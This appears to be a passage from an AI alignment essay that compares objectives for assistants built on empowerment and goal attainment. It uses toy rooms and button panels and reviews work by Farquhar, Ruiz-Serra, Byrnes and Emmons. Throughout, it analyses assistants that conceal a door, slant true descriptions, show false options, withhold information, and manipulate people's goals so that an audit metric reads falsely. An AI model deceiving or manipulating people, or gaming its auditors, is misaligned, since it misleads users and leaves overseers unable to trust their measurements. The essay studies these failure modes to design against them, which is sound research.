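Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove an AI's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The AI scores each action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate the score, it gives the delicate part a baseline value that doesn't depend on the action, even if the action would change that part in reality.

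In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the agent always calculates its reward as if the person were on the path, it gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

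A designer can set the baseline by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or freezing that part as it is now. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first method the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. Experiments alone cannot generally isolate these effects when they unfold over several steps.

If the designer scores actual control and freezes the person's beliefs, then in the room with the one-way door, concealing the door, disclosing it and waiting until period 2 all total 4.64 bits, because the simulated person never learns about the door and never leaves. Walling it up totals 4.00 bits. The assistant therefore has no incentive to hide the door or remove it, which none of the previous repairs achieved by itself.

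The assistant also has no incentive to mention the door. If each message carries a penalty of 0.1, it says nothing, and it leaves buttons 3 and 4 on the hidden panel unexplained for the same reason. Using the beliefs that an honest teacher would have given the person as the baseline doesn't help, because the assistant then gets credit for those beliefs without teaching them.

Freezing beliefs does more damage when the score depends on what people do. For example, the person who knows that their panel is broken presses only button 1. If the designer scores exercised control, the simulated person keeps pressing only button 1 even after a repair, because they still believe the panel is broken. The repair incurs a penalty of 0.5 and adds no exercised control, so the assistant leaves the panel broken.

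An assistant with no motive to influence people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation service, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. When the calculation held preferences at a baseline, users' real preferences drifted more slowly, without much loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. People's beliefs about their options may not be stable. An assistant that doesn't care what people believe might write a misleading label because an accurate one would be longer.

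### Measuring success without rewarding it

A designer could also keep a score out of training and use it only to check on the assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a measure for this purpose, the "satisfaction floor", which an auditor can calculate from records of how people use a system. The auditor divides the records into episodes, in each of which the person pursues one of N equally likely goals. P is the share of episodes in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing. K is the average number of listed goals that an episode achieves, intended or not, so K/N is the success rate to expect by chance. The floor is

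P log₂( P / (K/N) ) + (1 − P) log₂( (1 − P) / (1 − K/N) ).

This is a lower limit on how many bits the outcomes reveal about people's goals. The auditor doesn't need to know what people believe or what they would have done in other circumstances. The table shows this limit for someone who wants each lamp equally often. At the hidden panel, this person presses button 1 or 2 when they want a lamp they think they can't light.

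| Panel | Success rate | Success rate by chance | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 100% | 25% | 2 bits |
| Dummy | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| Hidden | 50% | 25% | 0.21 bits |
| Scrambled | 0% | 25% | 0.42 bits |

The scrambled panel scores twice as high as the hidden one, although its user never gets the right lamp. This is because the formula measures how far the success rate is from chance in either direction, and constant failure is also informative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the sign of P − K/N gives the direction. An auditor should therefore report the two success rates as well as the floor.

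Sampling error is a minor problem, since 1,000 episodes give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for a 50% success rate. It is harder to label what each person was trying to do and whether they succeeded. The auditor also has to choose the list of goals and decide where episodes begin and end. Like the bounds on goal attainment, the floor doesn't cover faked screens.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that rewarding a system on this measurement would corrupt the measurement. For example, an assistant at the dummy panel could persuade everyone to want lamp 1. The success rate would rise from 25% to 100%, and an auditor who still assumed four equally common goals would calculate a floor of 2 bits. But the lamps would reveal 0 bits, because everyone would have the same goal. Developers could create similar pressure without training on the floor, by repeatedly discarding versions of the assistant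 that score badly on it.

The measure also fails to detect the concealed door. People who don't know about the door won't try to leave through it, so the records would contain only people who wanted lamps and got them. An auditor could detect the concealment by telling a comparison group about the door and seeing whether some of them leave.

### Whose version of the truth

A designer who scores or penalises beliefs has to find out what people believe. If the designer asks them, the assistant can coach their answers. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of belief, because someone who presses only buttons 1 and 2 may think the others are useless or may just not want lamps 3 and 4. If the assistant estimates people's beliefs, it has the same incentive as under goal attainment to assume that they know the wiring. At the scrambled panel, that assumption raises the score from −1 to 2 bits.

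The designer also needs the true channel, and the assistant's model of it may be wrong. A penalty for false beliefs then becomes a penalty for disagreeing with the assistant. *A Fair Objective* suggests a version in which the robot compares people's expectations of one another with its own model of human behaviour. If people understand their neighbours better than the robot does, the robot can score higher by talking them out of accurate beliefs. A disagreement about what a neighbour will do is also harder to settle than one about buttons, which an engineer can resolve by testing the panel.

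Even with a perfect measure of the human's beliefs, the assistant could still choose which true statements to make. In the room with one door to a richer room and another to an empty cell, with λ = 3, actual control minus the penalty totals 4.63 bits if the assistant mentions only the richer room and 4.45 if it mentions both doors. The total rises to 4.98 bits if the assistant walls up the door to the cell and mentions the other door.

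The assistant can also choose how to describe an option. "You will have nothing to do" and "nobody will disturb you" may both be true of the cell. Suppose that, in the room with only the one-way door, the first description lowers the chance that the person leaves from 50% to 10%. Actual control over two periods then rises from 3.48 to 4.41 bits, which is more than walling up the door would give. The description also satisfies the accuracy rule, because the person knows exactly where the door leads.

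### Whether informing differs from manipulating

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that there may be no principled line between informing people and manipulating them, because people's goals are not fully settled and even plain facts can change what they want. A designer therefore can't define manipulation as interference with a fixed set of wishes.

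Byrnes traces the everyday distinction between counsel and manipulation to intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people see Bob's will as the real source of the action. This intuition treats a person's will as a starting point with no earlier causes, although every real decision has causes. Byrnes expects the distinction to restrain an AI less as the AI gets better at predicting how people respond to its actions. The words also express approval or disapproval, since people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't.

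This argument also counts against holding beliefs at a baseline. Byrnes considers an AI that gives people information but doesn't care what they conclude, and rejects it because it would explain things badly. To teach a new and unintuitive idea, a teacher has to notice where the student is confused and look for a way to help. An indifferent assistant that was merely ordered to speak would not make this effort.

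One commenter who replied to Byrnes describes deception without mentioning free will, as a case where one party causes another to have false beliefs and the other acts on them in a way that serves the first. This is enough to condemn the lie about the dummy panel, where V and W determine which beliefs are false. It doesn't settle whether a bleak but true description of the cell is manipulative.

Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for making people's values differ from what they would be if it did nothing. Byrnes objected that this would discourage the AI from telling people simple facts. Harms replied that the penalty should cover values but not plans. Hearing that a shop is closed changes someone's plan to go there, whereas intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection, but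 he still had no way to train this distinction into the brain-like AI that the essay is about.

Another commenter suggests that an AI should try to make people understand the evidence but be indifferent to the conclusion they draw. With goal attainment, a designer could approximate this by letting the person's knowledge change in the calculation while holding fixed their decision to stay or leave. In the room with the one-way door, early disclosure then totals 4.64 bits, because the person can reach five goals in each period and their departure doesn't count. Waiting until period 2 totals 4.32 bits, and concealing the door or walling it up totals 4.00. Slanting the description doesn't raise the assistant's score, and the scrambled panel still gets the worst possible score.

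This combination handles the two running examples better than any of the four repairs alone, but it has serious limits. An assistant that ignores what people do with information would tell a suicidal person that the roof is unlocked. It could also still raise its score by physically blocking people. If the person already knows about the one-way door and tries it half the time, walling it up scores 4.00 bits and leaving it open scores 3.48. The designer also has to separate what people know from what they want, and Byrnes doubts that anyone can do this cleanly because beliefs and desires are entangled.

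Abram Demski prefers to ask whether a change of mind is "legitimate". People usually trust their future opinions over their present ones, but not if they expect to form those opinions while drunk or deceived. Many people avoid heroin even though they would want more after trying it, because they don't consider that change in what they want legitimate. Byrnes finds this helpful but too imprecise to serve as a definition.

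Another commenter suggests something closer to a test, based on the idea that a manipulator leads every listener to the same conclusion, while the result of honest advice depends on the listener. A designer could try the assistant on simulated people, some who want quiet and some who want company. If it persuades all of them to stay in the room, it is probably steering them. But the test could miss an assistant that lets people choose between two conclusions it favors and steers them away from all others.

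Jacob Cannell had argued that empowerment is almost all that alignment needs. Cannell concedes that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to maximise their empowerment, but replies to Byrnes that every approach to alignment faces this trade-off.

### Withholding information under other objectives

Some evidence supports Cannell's reply. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant with no aims of its own. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. Neither necessarily sees the whole situation. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons even this assistant might hide information.

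The first reason an assistant might hide information is that it knows something it cannot say. A programmer asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the programmer's other software. If it can't send messages, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The programmer learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because every version left on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything for this reason if it can communicate freely or has no private information.

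To learn what a person prefers, the assistant may also show them something false, not just withhold information. Suppose someone has to choose between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing. The assistant can make one look like a graphics computer and use the person's choice to decide which type to pick for them later. It would not need to do this if it and the person could communicate freely.

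The third reason is human error, which can remain even when neither side has private information. In one example, a command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual tells the user which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells them only which is better. The model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and the user picks it 98% of the time. With the manual, they pick it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. The average reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant provides only the summary. The difference is small and comes from the assumed pattern of mistakes, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on real people.

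In another simulation, a human chose among five products, and the assistant could hide information that only the human had. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding this information for four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for the human. When the human was more reliable, hiding that much destroyed too much useful information.

This hiding doesn't have to give the human false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still judge probabilities correctly, although they may be less certain. A penalty for poorly calibrated beliefs would therefore miss it.

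Sharing the human's reward can also make an assistant more open about its failures. In another example, an assistant tries to install CUDA with a 50% chance of success. The user can then run an experiment, with a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the average reward from running the experiment is −0.5, so the user doesn't run it. If the assistant switches on a log that shows whether the installation worked, the user runs the experiment only after a success, and the average reward rises to 0.5. An assistant that maximizes the shared reward therefore reveals its errors. Lang and colleagues found that training on people's approval could instead favour hiding them.

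Other objectives can therefore also lead an assistant to withhold information, but the assistant in the room hides the one-way door for a different reason than in those three cases. It can talk freely, already knows how often the person would leave, and has no reason to think that leaving would be a mistake. It hides the door because its score falls when the person uses it. If it shared the person's reward, their wish to leave would be a reason to tell them about the door.
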